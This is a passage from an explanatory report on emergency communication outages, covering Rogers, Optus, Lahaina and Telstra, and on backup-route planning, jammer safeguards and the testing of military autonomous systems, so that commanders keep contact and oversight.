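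1 ÷ (5 + 2) ≈ 14%

The phases also differed from one another. Xona Partners say the industry treats changes to this kind of routing filter as high risk, even when earlier work has gone well.

Rogers has since installed overload protection, a separate management network and backup connections from other companies. It has also changed the risk algorithm and given its crisis teams phones on other networks. CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024) accepts that these measures addressed the cause. Xona Partners also criticised Rogers for notifying 911 providers late. Canada had no rule requiring such notice, while the United States requires phone companies to notify 911 centres within 30 minutes of discovering a relevant outage. Rogers argued that its operations centre had no connection, but someone elsewhere in the company could have notified the providers.

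### Optus, September 2025

Australians dial 000, known as Triple Zero, in an emergency. Phone companies pass these calls to Telstra, the country's largest operator, which answers them and transfers them to police, fire or ambulance services. On 18 September 2025, engineers at Nokia, a contractor for the phone company Optus, locked a gateway before upgrading a firewall but did not divert its traffic first. Ordinary calls soon went through another gateway, but most emergency calls did not.

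AAP reports that 455 of 605 emergency calls failed. An earlier situation report, released by the Department of Infrastructure, which is also responsible for communications, put the figure at 480 of 631. The death toll is less certain. The department linked the failure to three deaths, while RNZ (2025) gives two. South Australian police thought the outage was unlikely to have caused the death of one infant first counted among the victims.

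| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 September, shortly after midnight | Nokia locks the gateway |
| Within about an hour | Two alerts go off, and nobody investigates them properly |
| 10:13 am to 2:11 pm | Five customers tell Optus that they can't reach Triple Zero, but call-centre staff don't pass this on |
| 1:31 pm | South Australia's ambulance service alerts Optus, which then tests emergency calls |
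| 1:51 pm | Optus declares a major incident |
| 2:20 pm | Optus tells Nokia to unlock the gateway, and service returns within minutes |
| 2:45 pm | Optus emails the department |
| 3:17 pm | Optus phones Telstra's emergency-call team |
| 19 September, about 3:30 pm | The department learns the full scale of the failure |

The times of events up to the repair come from an independent review led by Kerry Schott, a former senior public servant, as summarised by TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society. Optus staff had evidence of the failure well before 1:31 pm. But the call-centre script focused on whether the caller was in immediate danger, and Optus monitored emergency calls as a national total, which hid a failure in a few states. Telstra's emergency-call staff did not notice the failure either, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*.

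The authorities then received late and misleading information. SBS's *Optus sent triple-zero outage notification to the wrong email address, department says* reports that Optus sent the department's notice to an address the department had replaced seven days earlier. A typing error also kept Optus's first email from reaching Telstra. At 2:52 pm, Optus told the department that the fault was fixed and 10 calls may have been affected (Optus, 2025), so to officials the fault looked small and already over. In *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, the department's deputy secretary, James Chisholm, said that the department did not learn the full impact until the regulator told it the next afternoon.

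Schott counted at least ten mistakes and blamed them on a lack of care and discipline. *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a post on the software engineer's blog Surfing Complexity, disputes this. It points out that the engineer who locked the gateway was correctly following a procedure that three reviewers had approved, and says Schott's review should have examined why each decision made sense at the time. Nokia had a newer procedure, which it had used at the same exchange weeks before, so Schott was right that somebody chose badly. But following the chosen procedure more strictly would not have helped the engineer on duty, because it lacked the essential step.

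Two precautions also made things worse. An Optus engineer had decided to isolate the firewall, although earlier upgrades of the same kind had not required it. Optus had cut the time a phone spends trying to connect an emergency call from 600 seconds to 10, so that certain Google phones would retry sooner. During the outage, the shorter limit seems to have made phones less likely to find another network.

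Optus has restored the 600-second limit and says it now monitors emergency calls around the clock. The government has tightened the rules on reporting outages and planned compulsory tests of phones and networks every six months. In July 2026 the regulator, ACMA (2026), took Optus to court, alleging 1,005 breaches of two obligations to carry emergency calls.

### Lahaina, August 2023

The third failure was mainly physical. Maui Now's *Critical minutes* describes how a grass fire above Lahaina, on the Hawaiian island of Maui, grew out of control after someone reported it at 2:55 pm on 8 August 2023. It destroyed most of the historic town and killed 101 people, according to the state's first report. Maui Now's *AG releases comprehensive timeline of Aug. 8-9 Lahaina wildfire* reports that three other fires were burning on the island at the same time. Power was out across much of the area, and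 phone service, including 911, failed in West Maui that day.

The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reports that firefighters learned only at 4:11 pm that the power was off, 76 minutes after the fire was first reported. Hawaiian Electric, the electricity company, later said the power had already been off for more than six hours when the fire was reported. If so, it took over seven hours for crews to find out. Anyone who doesn't know whether a fallen line is live has to keep themselves and others away from it, which slows an evacuation.

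News from the fire was also slow to reach officials. Herman Andaya, then head of Maui's emergency agency, was at a conference on another island. Civil Beat (2024) quotes an assessment, "I cannot see us stopping anything", that apparently never reached him. More than an hour later he asked an assistant in his office whether the fire had destroyed any buildings in West Maui, and she didn't know.

The agency did not sound its outdoor sirens. Andaya later defended this by saying people might have mistaken them for a tsunami warning and gone uphill, towards the fire. Since he objected to the sirens themselves, better information might not have changed his mind. But it could have led to an earlier warning by other means or request for help. He resigned nine days after the fire.

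Newsday reports that a review for the Maui Fire Department made more than 100 recommendations. The state also commissioned three reports on the fire. The last, summarised in the U.S. Fire Administration's *Phase 3 Report on Lahaina Fire Released* (2025), sets priorities for the state's next actions. Hawaii has since appointed its first state fire marshal in more than four decades, but only another large fire or a realistic exercise will show whether information moves faster.

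### Telstra, July 2026

Telstra itself had a more recent failure on 8 July 2026, when a device that keeps parts of its mobile network synchronised restarted with the wrong date. BTW Media reports that Telstra had not installed a software update on the device and had not documented an earlier design change for its maintenance team. At its peak, the fault affected about 45% of mobile calls and data sessions.

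Telstra told the public sooner than Rogers or Optus had. Its chief executive said in *Triple Zero Senate Inquiry, opening statement from Vicki Brady* that the company posted a notice at 6:38 am, before it knew how large the problem was. Staff also made successful test calls to Triple Zero, but BTW Media reported that 604 emergency calls encountered an error while 58,835 connected.

A few test calls will probably miss a fault that affects only 1% of calls. If the failures had been spread evenly, staff would have needed to make about 300 calls to have a 95% chance of encountering one. At Optus, where three-quarters of emergency calls failed, three calls from different phones in the affected area would have had a 98% chance of finding the fault. A control room should therefore test at once, but keep looking for a fault even if the tests succeed.

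### What carries over to autonomous systems

None of these networks chose to cut anyone off. Software and automatic equipment had a smaller part in each case:

| Case | Main cause | Role of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Rogers | Engineers deleted a filter | An algorithm had rated the change low-risk; the outer routers then flooded the core |
| Optus | Engineers locked a gateway without diverting traffic | The network moved ordinary calls to other gateways but not emergency calls |
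| Lahaina | Damage and power failure in a fire and high winds | None known in the loss of contact |
| Telstra | A timing device restarted with the wrong date | Equipment that relied on the device fell out of step |

The lesson from Rogers applies almost unchanged when an autonomous system breaks a network, because the staff who repair it still need phones that don't use it. The Optus case is relevant too, because automated cyber defence could also block one service and leave the rest working. In a disaster, thousands of people call the same number within minutes. Security software might mistake this for an attack and block the calls, though this is an inference and none of these inquiries describes such a case.

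Since 1 November 2025, Australian mobile companies have had to "wilt" their networks when their core network fails. This means switching off their masts so that phones look for a rival's network instead of staying on the broken one. The rule could have helped Rogers' customers. But according to the situation report on Optus, it is doubtful that the rule would have applied there, because other calls and data still worked and wilting would have cut off every customer in the affected states. If a company lets software decide when to wilt, a false alarm could disconnect a region during a flood. A person should be able to reverse the shutdown from outside the company's own network.

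Other lessons don't transfer to outages caused by autonomous systems. Engineers at Rogers and Optus could restore service by undoing a known change, and the equipment did not repeat the fault. An autonomous system may cut the link again if the same trigger recurs, so somebody has to change its settings or switch it off before trusting the repair. These companies also had no opponent trying to prolong the outage. We can't tell from four large failures how often autonomous systems will cause similar ones.

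Counter-drone jammers pose a separate risk that played no part in these four cases. A jammer protecting a stadium could block an ambulance crew's radio, just as the patrol ship's jammer blocks the ship's own satellite terminal. The jammer's operator should therefore have a supervisor within ICS and stand close enough to the incident commander to hear an order to stop.

### The first hour without contact

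Suppose a wildfire is approaching a town 40 kilometres from the county's emergency operations centre, and every phone, radio and data link between them has failed. People in both places should take six steps in the first hour.

1. **Declare the loss within 5 minutes.** Any dispatcher may do this once two separate routes have failed, without waiting to learn the cause. The declaration lists which channels have failed and which still work. Somebody who isn't repairing the network then tells other agencies and the public, and the operators of any jammer or automated network software check whether it is responsible.

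2. **Appoint a local commander within 10 minutes.** The senior qualified officer in the town takes command and names a deputy. A vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres an hour needs 40 minutes each way, so the town would wait at least 80 minutes for an answer from the centre. The commander therefore needs authority, granted in advance, over anything more urgent, such as ordering an evacuation or closing a road. Decisions that affect other towns, such as where to send the county's reserve crews, stay with the centre.

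3. **Send people and vehicles within 20 minutes.** Drivers carry a written first report to the centre by two different roads. If each road has an 80% chance of staying open, at least one copy gets through 96% of the time, provided that the same fire can't close both. The commander also posts crews at known places, such as schools and fire stations, where residents can report emergencies in person.

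4. **Fix meeting times within 30 minutes.** Each agency sends someone to the command post every half hour, and the commander sends somebody to look for any agency that misses a meeting. A vehicle leaves for the centre after each one. When it arrives, its news is 40 minutes old, and by the time the next vehicle comes it is 70 minutes old. Staff at the centre should put the age of the information on their map.

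5. **Record decisions from the start.** A clerk writes down each decision, the time, who made it, and what that person knew and did not know. Paper is enough. Investigators of the Lahaina fire had to reconstruct its first 90 minutes from radio traffic, police body cameras and text messages.

6. **Reconcile accounts when links return.** The commander keeps the temporary authority until the centre has heard a briefing and confirmed who is in charge. Both sides then compare their logs, cancel orders that events have overtaken and look for requests that nobody answered.

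The first step depends on having the right phone numbers. During an earlier Telstra outage, staff had to transfer emergency calls by hand and found that the company had the wrong backup numbers for eight emergency services. iTnews' *Telstra explains why Triple Zero transfers failed* reports that 148 transfers failed and one man died of a cardiac arrest. Staff should dial every number on the list regularly and whenever an agency announces a change.

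In the last step, finding people whose calls failed is more urgent than establishing what happened. Optus began checking on these people only in the evening, partly because it had trouble extracting the call records, according to an early company account released by the Department of Infrastructure. Phone companies should practise producing a list of failed calls before an outage. After its 2026 failure, Telstra made 639 welfare checks and found seven people who still needed help, according to The Daily Aus' *Telstra faces Senate inquiry after major outage last week*.

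## Building and testing communications that survive

In the wildfire example, the town can send a driver when every phone and radio fails. The patrol ship's crew can't reach headquarters by road and has only one long-range link. They need other ways to communicate, an agreed order for trying them, and tests that show each one works while the jammer is running.

### Writing a PACE plan

A PACE plan lists primary, alternate, contingency and emergency communication routes, with rules for moving from one to the next. *Leveraging the PACE Plan into the Emergency Communications Ecosystem* (2023), guidance from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, sets five conditions for a good plan. Both ends need working equipment and trained users for every route. Setting up a backup must not disrupt other operations. Each route must be able to carry what people need to send. The plan must list every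 route and the event that triggers the switch to it. No route may depend on something that has already failed, so email, Facebook and text messages on one phone count as a single route if they all use the same mobile data connection.

Suppose the navy fits the patrol ship with a shortwave radio, which can reach beyond the horizon without a satellite. The captain's plan for reaching headquarters could then be:

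| Step | Route | When to start using it | What it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Satellite terminal | Normal use | Text, images and speech |
| Alternate | Short-range radio to the second patrol boat, which forwards the report through its own satellite terminal | The jammer starts, or headquarters has acknowledged nothing for 2 minutes | Speech, which the other crew writes down |
| Contingency | Shortwave radio direct to headquarters | Still no acknowledgement after 5 minutes | The 300-character report, in 28 seconds |
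| Emergency | Two sailors in the ship's inflatable boat | Still no acknowledgement after 10 minutes | Anything on paper or a memory card |

The crew can observe every trigger from on board. Starting the jammer is itself a trigger, because everyone knows it blocks the satellite terminal and waiting for proof would waste two minutes. The last step begins when the captain's lost-contact authority takes effect. At 10 metres per second, the inflatable boat needs about 8 minutes to reach the second patrol boat 5 kilometres away, or more than an hour to reach a port 40 kilometres away. The captain may reasonably refuse to send two sailors out while drones are attacking.

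CISA also tells planners to consider incoming and outgoing messages separately. With the jammer on deck, the captain may not be able to hear the second patrol boat even though its crew can hear the captain. The boat's crew could confirm receipt with a signal lamp, which works at that distance on a clear night and is immune to radio jamming.

Headquarters has to follow the same plan. If nobody ashore is listening to the shortwave radio, the captain's third route is useless. The ship should also return to an earlier route only after headquarters has acknowledged a message on it. Otherwise, the ship and headquarters may keep switching routes and missing each other.

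The outside channel needs its own plan. If the captain can't call the emergency number by satellite, a merchant ship within marine radio range might be able to call it. Failing that, headquarters can make the call once it has the captain's report. As a last resort, the captain can signal with a movement that the opposing side's shore radar can see, such as a slow turn away from the boundary.

A communications plan that works for routine traffic may still be useless for explanations. Modern War Institute's *PACE Communications Card* (2025) gives a worked example for an army division. The primary route is a set of chat rooms for orders, maps and small files. The alternate is a satellite link that transmits for 30 to 60 seconds at a time and carries only metadata, not free text. The contingency route carries only metadata and tracks, which show where units are. If the chat rooms were down, a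 commander who had to explain why a machine had opened fire would need to skip the alternate and contingency routes and use the emergency one, a shortwave radio or a courier.

#### Trying every route at once

Breaking Defense's *Picking up the PACE* (2026) reports that Lieutenant General Matthew McFarlane, who commands the US Army's I Corps, called traditional PACE plans "dead" at a conference in August. He argued that users who respond to each failure manually can't keep up with an opponent who jams several bands at once. He also warned that any transmission can reveal a unit's position. He prefers a mesh network, in which software splits each message, encrypts the pieces and sends them over several kinds of link at the same time.

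McFarlane is right about the delay. The patrol ship's crew takes ten minutes to reach the last step, but could send the same report over the first three routes in about a minute. A ship running a powerful jammer is already easy to find, so the extra transmissions would add little danger. A crew that is trying to hide should instead send one short message and go quiet.

But a mesh network can't fully replace the list. The software that chooses the routes is an automated network manager, like those involved in the Facebook and AWS outages, and if it fails, all its routes may fail too. The crew still needs one route that this software doesn't control.

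### Why four routes may amount to one

Suppose each of the ship's four routes is unavailable 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four are down at once is:

0.05⁴ ≈ 0.000006

That is about 6 times in a million, or 3 minutes a year.

Now suppose that a tenth of each route's failures come from one cause that stops all four. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The shared cause is present 0.5% of the time (a tenth of 5%), and each route fails for its own reasons in the other 4.5%:

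0.005 + 0.045⁴ ≈ 0.005

All four routes are now down together about 0.5% of the time, or 44 hours a year, which is 800 times as often as before. Adding a fifth route with the same weakness would make almost no difference. Reducing the shared fraction from a tenth to a hundredth would cut the 44 hours to about 4.

The annual figure also doesn't show when the failures happen. If the jammer is the shared cause, the 44 hours will fall on nights when drones are attacking.

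Armies have repeatedly lost their main and backup links together. Field Artillery Professional Bulletin (2026), a US Army publication, lists the British radios that failed at Arnhem in 1944, the satellite and shortwave links of the Bravo Two Zero patrol in 1991, and the radio and satellite links at Nasiriyah in 2003, where it attributes friendly fire to the failure. These cases are a reason to look for a shared cause, though some of the links may have failed together by coincidence.

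### Removing shared causes

Planners can start by listing each route's power source, clock, supplier and management network, and looking for anything that more than one route depends on. A PACE template from the State of Indiana has a space for each route's provider, which makes a shared supplier easy to spot.

#### Power and timing

The shortwave radio should have its own battery, so that it still works if the ship's electrical system fails. If the radio draws 20 watts while listening and 250 watts while sending, it would use about 143 watt-hours over the six hours of the lost-contact order, with a 28-second report every half hour. That is well within the capacity of a large car battery. But batteries age without anyone noticing, so the crew has to test this one regularly by running the radio from it.

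Clocks are easier to overlook. Radios that hop between frequencies must agree on the time, and many take it from navigation satellites. Drones use those satellites too, so anti-drone jammers often block the satellite signals. A jammer could therefore stop a radio without transmitting anywhere near the radio's frequency. A good quartz clock inside the radio would avoid this. If it drifts by one part in a hundred million, it will be less than a millisecond off after a day. But somebody must set it correctly, and Telstra's engineers found that a wrong clock can be harder to detect than a missing one.

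#### Suppliers and management networks

At the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, attackers exploited a shared management network in KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat. Ukrainian forces were among its users. According to Viasat's account, published the next month, the attackers entered through a badly configured remote-access device, reached the network that managed customers' modems, and sent the modems legitimate commands that overwrote part of their memory.

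Tens of thousands of modems across Europe stopped working, although the satellite was undamaged. A German manufacturer lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia. A Ukrainian official first described a huge loss of communications, but later said that the military had mainly used landlines, with satellite as a backup. If so, the landlines protected Ukraine's forces because they didn't depend on the modems or the network that managed them.

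A ship with two KA-SAT terminals would probably have lost both. Each route therefore needs its own management network, separate from the traffic it carries. Separate networks cost more and give attackers more logins to steal.

On 24 July 2025, Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, failed worldwide for about two and a half hours without being attacked. NV's *Global Starlink failure cuts off Ukraine’s battlefield comms* (2025) quotes the company's explanation, a "failure of key internal software services that operate the core network". Broadband Breakfast's *Starlink Software Failure Causes Global Outage* reports that Starlink announced full recovery nearly four hours after first acknowledging the problem.

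Ukraine had received more than 50,000 Starlink terminals by April 2025, according to Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications*. If a shell hit one terminal, another could replace it, but a fault in the core software could stop them all. Kyiv Independent's *Global Starlink outage affects Ukrainian soldiers on the frontlines* notes that hospitals and schools near the front relied on the same service. Kohanets' *Global Starlink Failure Temporarily Shuts Down Ukraine's Military Comms* reports the commander of Ukraine's drone forces as saying that, during a global outage, missions continued without live video and crews used attack drones for reconnaissance. His units could evidently still fly, but headquarters staff who relied on the video could no longer watch the missions.

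A supplier can also cut service on purpose. In February 2026, SpaceX began allowing only approved terminals to work in Ukraine, which cut off the terminals Russian troops were using. A Ukrainian adviser claimed that Russian command had collapsed, but Reuters could not immediately establish the scale of the shutdown, according to Večernji list's *Rusi paralizirani na bojištu, Ukrajinci*.

The Russians had backups, but switching to them reportedly brought new problems. Trud's *Спирането на Starlink връща руските войници в ''Тъмните векове''* cites a Ukrainian analyst who said the Russian radios, mobile networks, Wi-Fi bridges and optical cables were much more vulnerable. A Greek news report says the Ukrainians intercepted radio orders, sometimes a day before the Russians carried them out. A pro-Ukrainian partisan group quoted in tportal's *Paralizirano rusko zapovjedništvo* claimed that Russian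 jammers often disrupted their own side's backup radios. This claim is unconfirmed and comes from one side in the war, but the same thing could easily happen on the patrol ship if its planners tested the backups only with the jammer off.

Ukrainian forces later faced restrictions too. One corps cancelled some drone missions in October 2026 after new limits on Starlink, according to NV's *Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h* (2026). *New Starlink restrictions disrupt Ukrainian drone missions* (Katola, 2026) reports an activist's suggestion that the Trump administration might have asked for the limits, but the reason for them is not established.

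Adding a second supplier means paying for more equipment, training and spare parts. The two suppliers may also rent the same ground station, cable or cloud service, so the navy should make them disclose what they share.

#### Frequencies that friendly jammers must avoid

US forces use a joint restricted frequency list to protect important frequencies from their own jammers. "Taboo" frequencies, such as international distress channels, are too important for friendly forces ever to jam. "Protected" frequencies carry friendly traffic for a particular operation, usually for a limited time. "Guarded" frequencies are enemy frequencies that intelligence staff want to keep listening to.

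For the patrol ship, the navy could list the marine distress channel and the shortwave frequencies as taboo and program the jammer not to transmit on them. Deciding whether to protect the satellite terminal's band is harder, because protecting it permanently would prevent the jammer from stopping drones that use the same band.

The list has other weaknesses. It doesn't stop stray power from neighbouring frequencies, so the jammer also needs filters or a gap on either side of each protected band. It goes out of date whenever a radio changes frequency. And an opponent who obtains it knows which frequencies to use to control its drones.

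#### Scheduled pauses

If the jammer always stops after seven minutes to let the captain report, an opponent could learn the pattern. The navy could instead vary the running time between four and seven minutes, on a schedule that the ship and headquarters both calculate from a shared secret key. The longest normal silence would still be seven minutes, and headquarters would know when to listen.

This would leave the ship without jamming about 27% of the time instead of 22%, because the average run is shorter. An opponent could also still wait for the jamming to stop. If the filters are good enough, the jammer could pause only in the satellite terminal's band and keep jamming the others.

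#### A manual cutoff

The bridge needs a switch that cuts power to the jammer's transmitter over a dedicated wire, so that neither the jammer's software nor the ship's network can override it. The jammer should then stay off until a person resets it. If security software has isolated the satellite router, the crew similarly needs a cable connection at the router and printed instructions for restoring it.

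A manual cutoff can fail too. A sailor may hit it by accident, and an intruder aboard could use it to disable the ship's defences. Fire or smoke may keep the crew from reaching it. A second switch elsewhere would solve that problem but increase the chance of an accident. The crew should operate both switches during every exercise, because a switch left unused for two years may no longer work.

### A test programme

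The patrol ship's plan rests on assumptions that testers should check by cutting the links, without telling the crew or headquarters which channel will fail or when. They should disconnect the antenna rather than ask people to pretend it has failed, because pretending won't reveal whether a supposedly separate radio takes its time signal from the same antenna.

Tests should disable one channel at a time, then several together. CISA recommends practising cascading failures, in which one loss leads to another. Testers can switch off the main power supply, block the navigation signal, run the jammer at full strength or lock administrators out of the network. In at least one test, a channel should work but nobody should answer.

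| Measure | How to record it | Illustrative pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first report | From the cut until a watch officer has read the report | Under 10 minutes |
| Understanding | The watch officer writes down what happened, who or what acted, and what the captain intends; an umpire checks the answers | No serious mistake |
| Authority | Umpires compare the machines' logs and the crew's decisions with the lost-contact order | No forbidden action |
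| Return of the link | Umpires record when permissions return and whether anyone acts on an old message | No early recovery; captain reports and hands back temporary authority |

The first two measures can conflict. A crew that knows it is being timed may send "UNDER ATTACK" within seconds, when a complete report a minute later would help headquarters understand the situation better. Testers should therefore count a fast report that headquarters misunderstands as a failure.

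In a Modern War Institute article on recovering permissions, Oktenli suggests plotting a weapon's permission state throughout a test. The graph would show whether the weapon loses permissions when it should, regains them too early or flickers between states under pulsed jamming. Testers could also change the software version during the test to see whether an old permission survives.

An umpire aboard needs a separate radio to stop the exercise, and the crew should unload the gun. Neighbouring forces should know an exercise is taking place, even though the crew doesn't know what will fail.

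#### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the ship passes 60 trials in a row. If its true failure rate were 5%, it would still have this much chance of doing so:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

If a ship passes all 60 trials, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 5%. They can't conclude that the rate is below 1%, because a ship with a 1% failure rate would pass all 60 trials more than half the time. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after trials with no failures is 3 divided by the number of trials. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.5% takes about 600.

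At one trial a week, 60 trials take 14 months and 600 take more than 11 years. The ship will receive many software updates in that time, and each could introduce a new fault. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and take place in conditions similar to the ones that matter. Sixty tests in one calm week with the same crew provide much less evidence than 60 independent trials. The navy will learn more by varying the crew, the weather and the cause of failure.

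### What US testing rules and the Atlantic Council ask for

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which contains the main US rules for testing military AI, covers parts of this programme. It governs operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers must assess whether users can predict what a system will do, including outside its expected operating conditions, and whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time. They must combine live tests with simulations to explore failures and degraded conditions safely. They must also support ways of monitoring systems in service, such as automatic alerts and mechanisms for disengaging a system or returning it to earlier software or a safer mode.

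The manual requires an independent set of test data that the developers never see. The set must include examples unlike those used in training. For the patrol ship's jammer, these could be recordings of fishing boats' radios or of a new friendly radio.

The manual's test procedures do not explicitly require testers to cut communications and measure whether a commander can still report. Oktenli says the manual directs tests to include cognitive electronic attack, meaning AI-guided jamming or other electronic attack, but the manual mentions this only as an example, so a programme office could interpret the requirement more narrowly. His claim that the rules do not yet make the permission state over time a standard measurement is better supported.

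A larger gap is that the manual, as issued in December 2024, does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The Pentagon intended to add both once test methods had matured. A jammer or network-defence agent that uses reinforcement learning would therefore fall outside the manual, although its behaviour may be among the hardest to predict. Other testing rules, including those in Directive 3000.09, could still apply.

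In the Atlantic Council's August report, *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) recommends testing AI under battlefield conditions that were not in its training, with testers acting as the opponent. Daniels also wants clearer authority over AI systems throughout their life, faster feedback between the companies that make them and the troops who use them, and military education that gives users justified confidence. He thinks the armed forces can learn from how John Deere and Tesla earned users' trust in autonomous machines.

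Leidos, Primer AI, Latent AI and Edge Case supported the report, and companies like these could gain from more military spending on AI and testing. The council says that donors have no control over its conclusions. The case for testing under unfamiliar conditions is sound regardless of who supported the report, but the assumption that AI is the right way to work through a loss of communications calls for more caution, since a shortwave radio and a trained operator may be cheaper.

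### Why a successful exercise may not predict a crisis

A system that passes every test may still face something new during an attack. ARI warns that the behaviour of machine-learning systems can't be reliably predicted outside their training conditions. Testers can add unusual conditions, but they can't list everything an opponent might try. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) describe checking a system's intended operating limits as an open research question.

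Technical tests may also miss what matters to a commander. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) notes that measures of a system's technical performance may not correspond directly to its performance in operations. A jammer might block 99% of test drones but leave the ship's captain unable to explain a single shot. A satellite terminal might reconnect in 90 seconds, as specified, but have to compete with every other ship in the fleet trying to reconnect.

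People also behave differently in an exercise than in a real crisis. The patrol ship's crew may not know which link will fail, but they know that nobody is trying to kill them. They have slept, the umpire will stop the test if it becomes dangerous, and headquarters staff don't have to decide whether silence means war. Crews also learn which faults testers tend to choose. A captain who has seen the satellite terminal fail in five exercises may become very good at handling only that fault.

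A real adversary could watch the exercises, identify the backup radio's frequency and jam it along with the main link. Testers can imitate this by letting an independent team study the ship and choose its own methods, but the team must still observe safety limits that an enemy would ignore.

The navy can check exercise results against real outages. When a storm, a supplier or the ship's own jammer cuts a link, the navy can record the same four measures that it uses in tests. These results should be more realistic because nobody prepared for that particular outage. But most such outages will happen in peacetime, when a late report does little harm, so the navy should expect worse results in a crisis.
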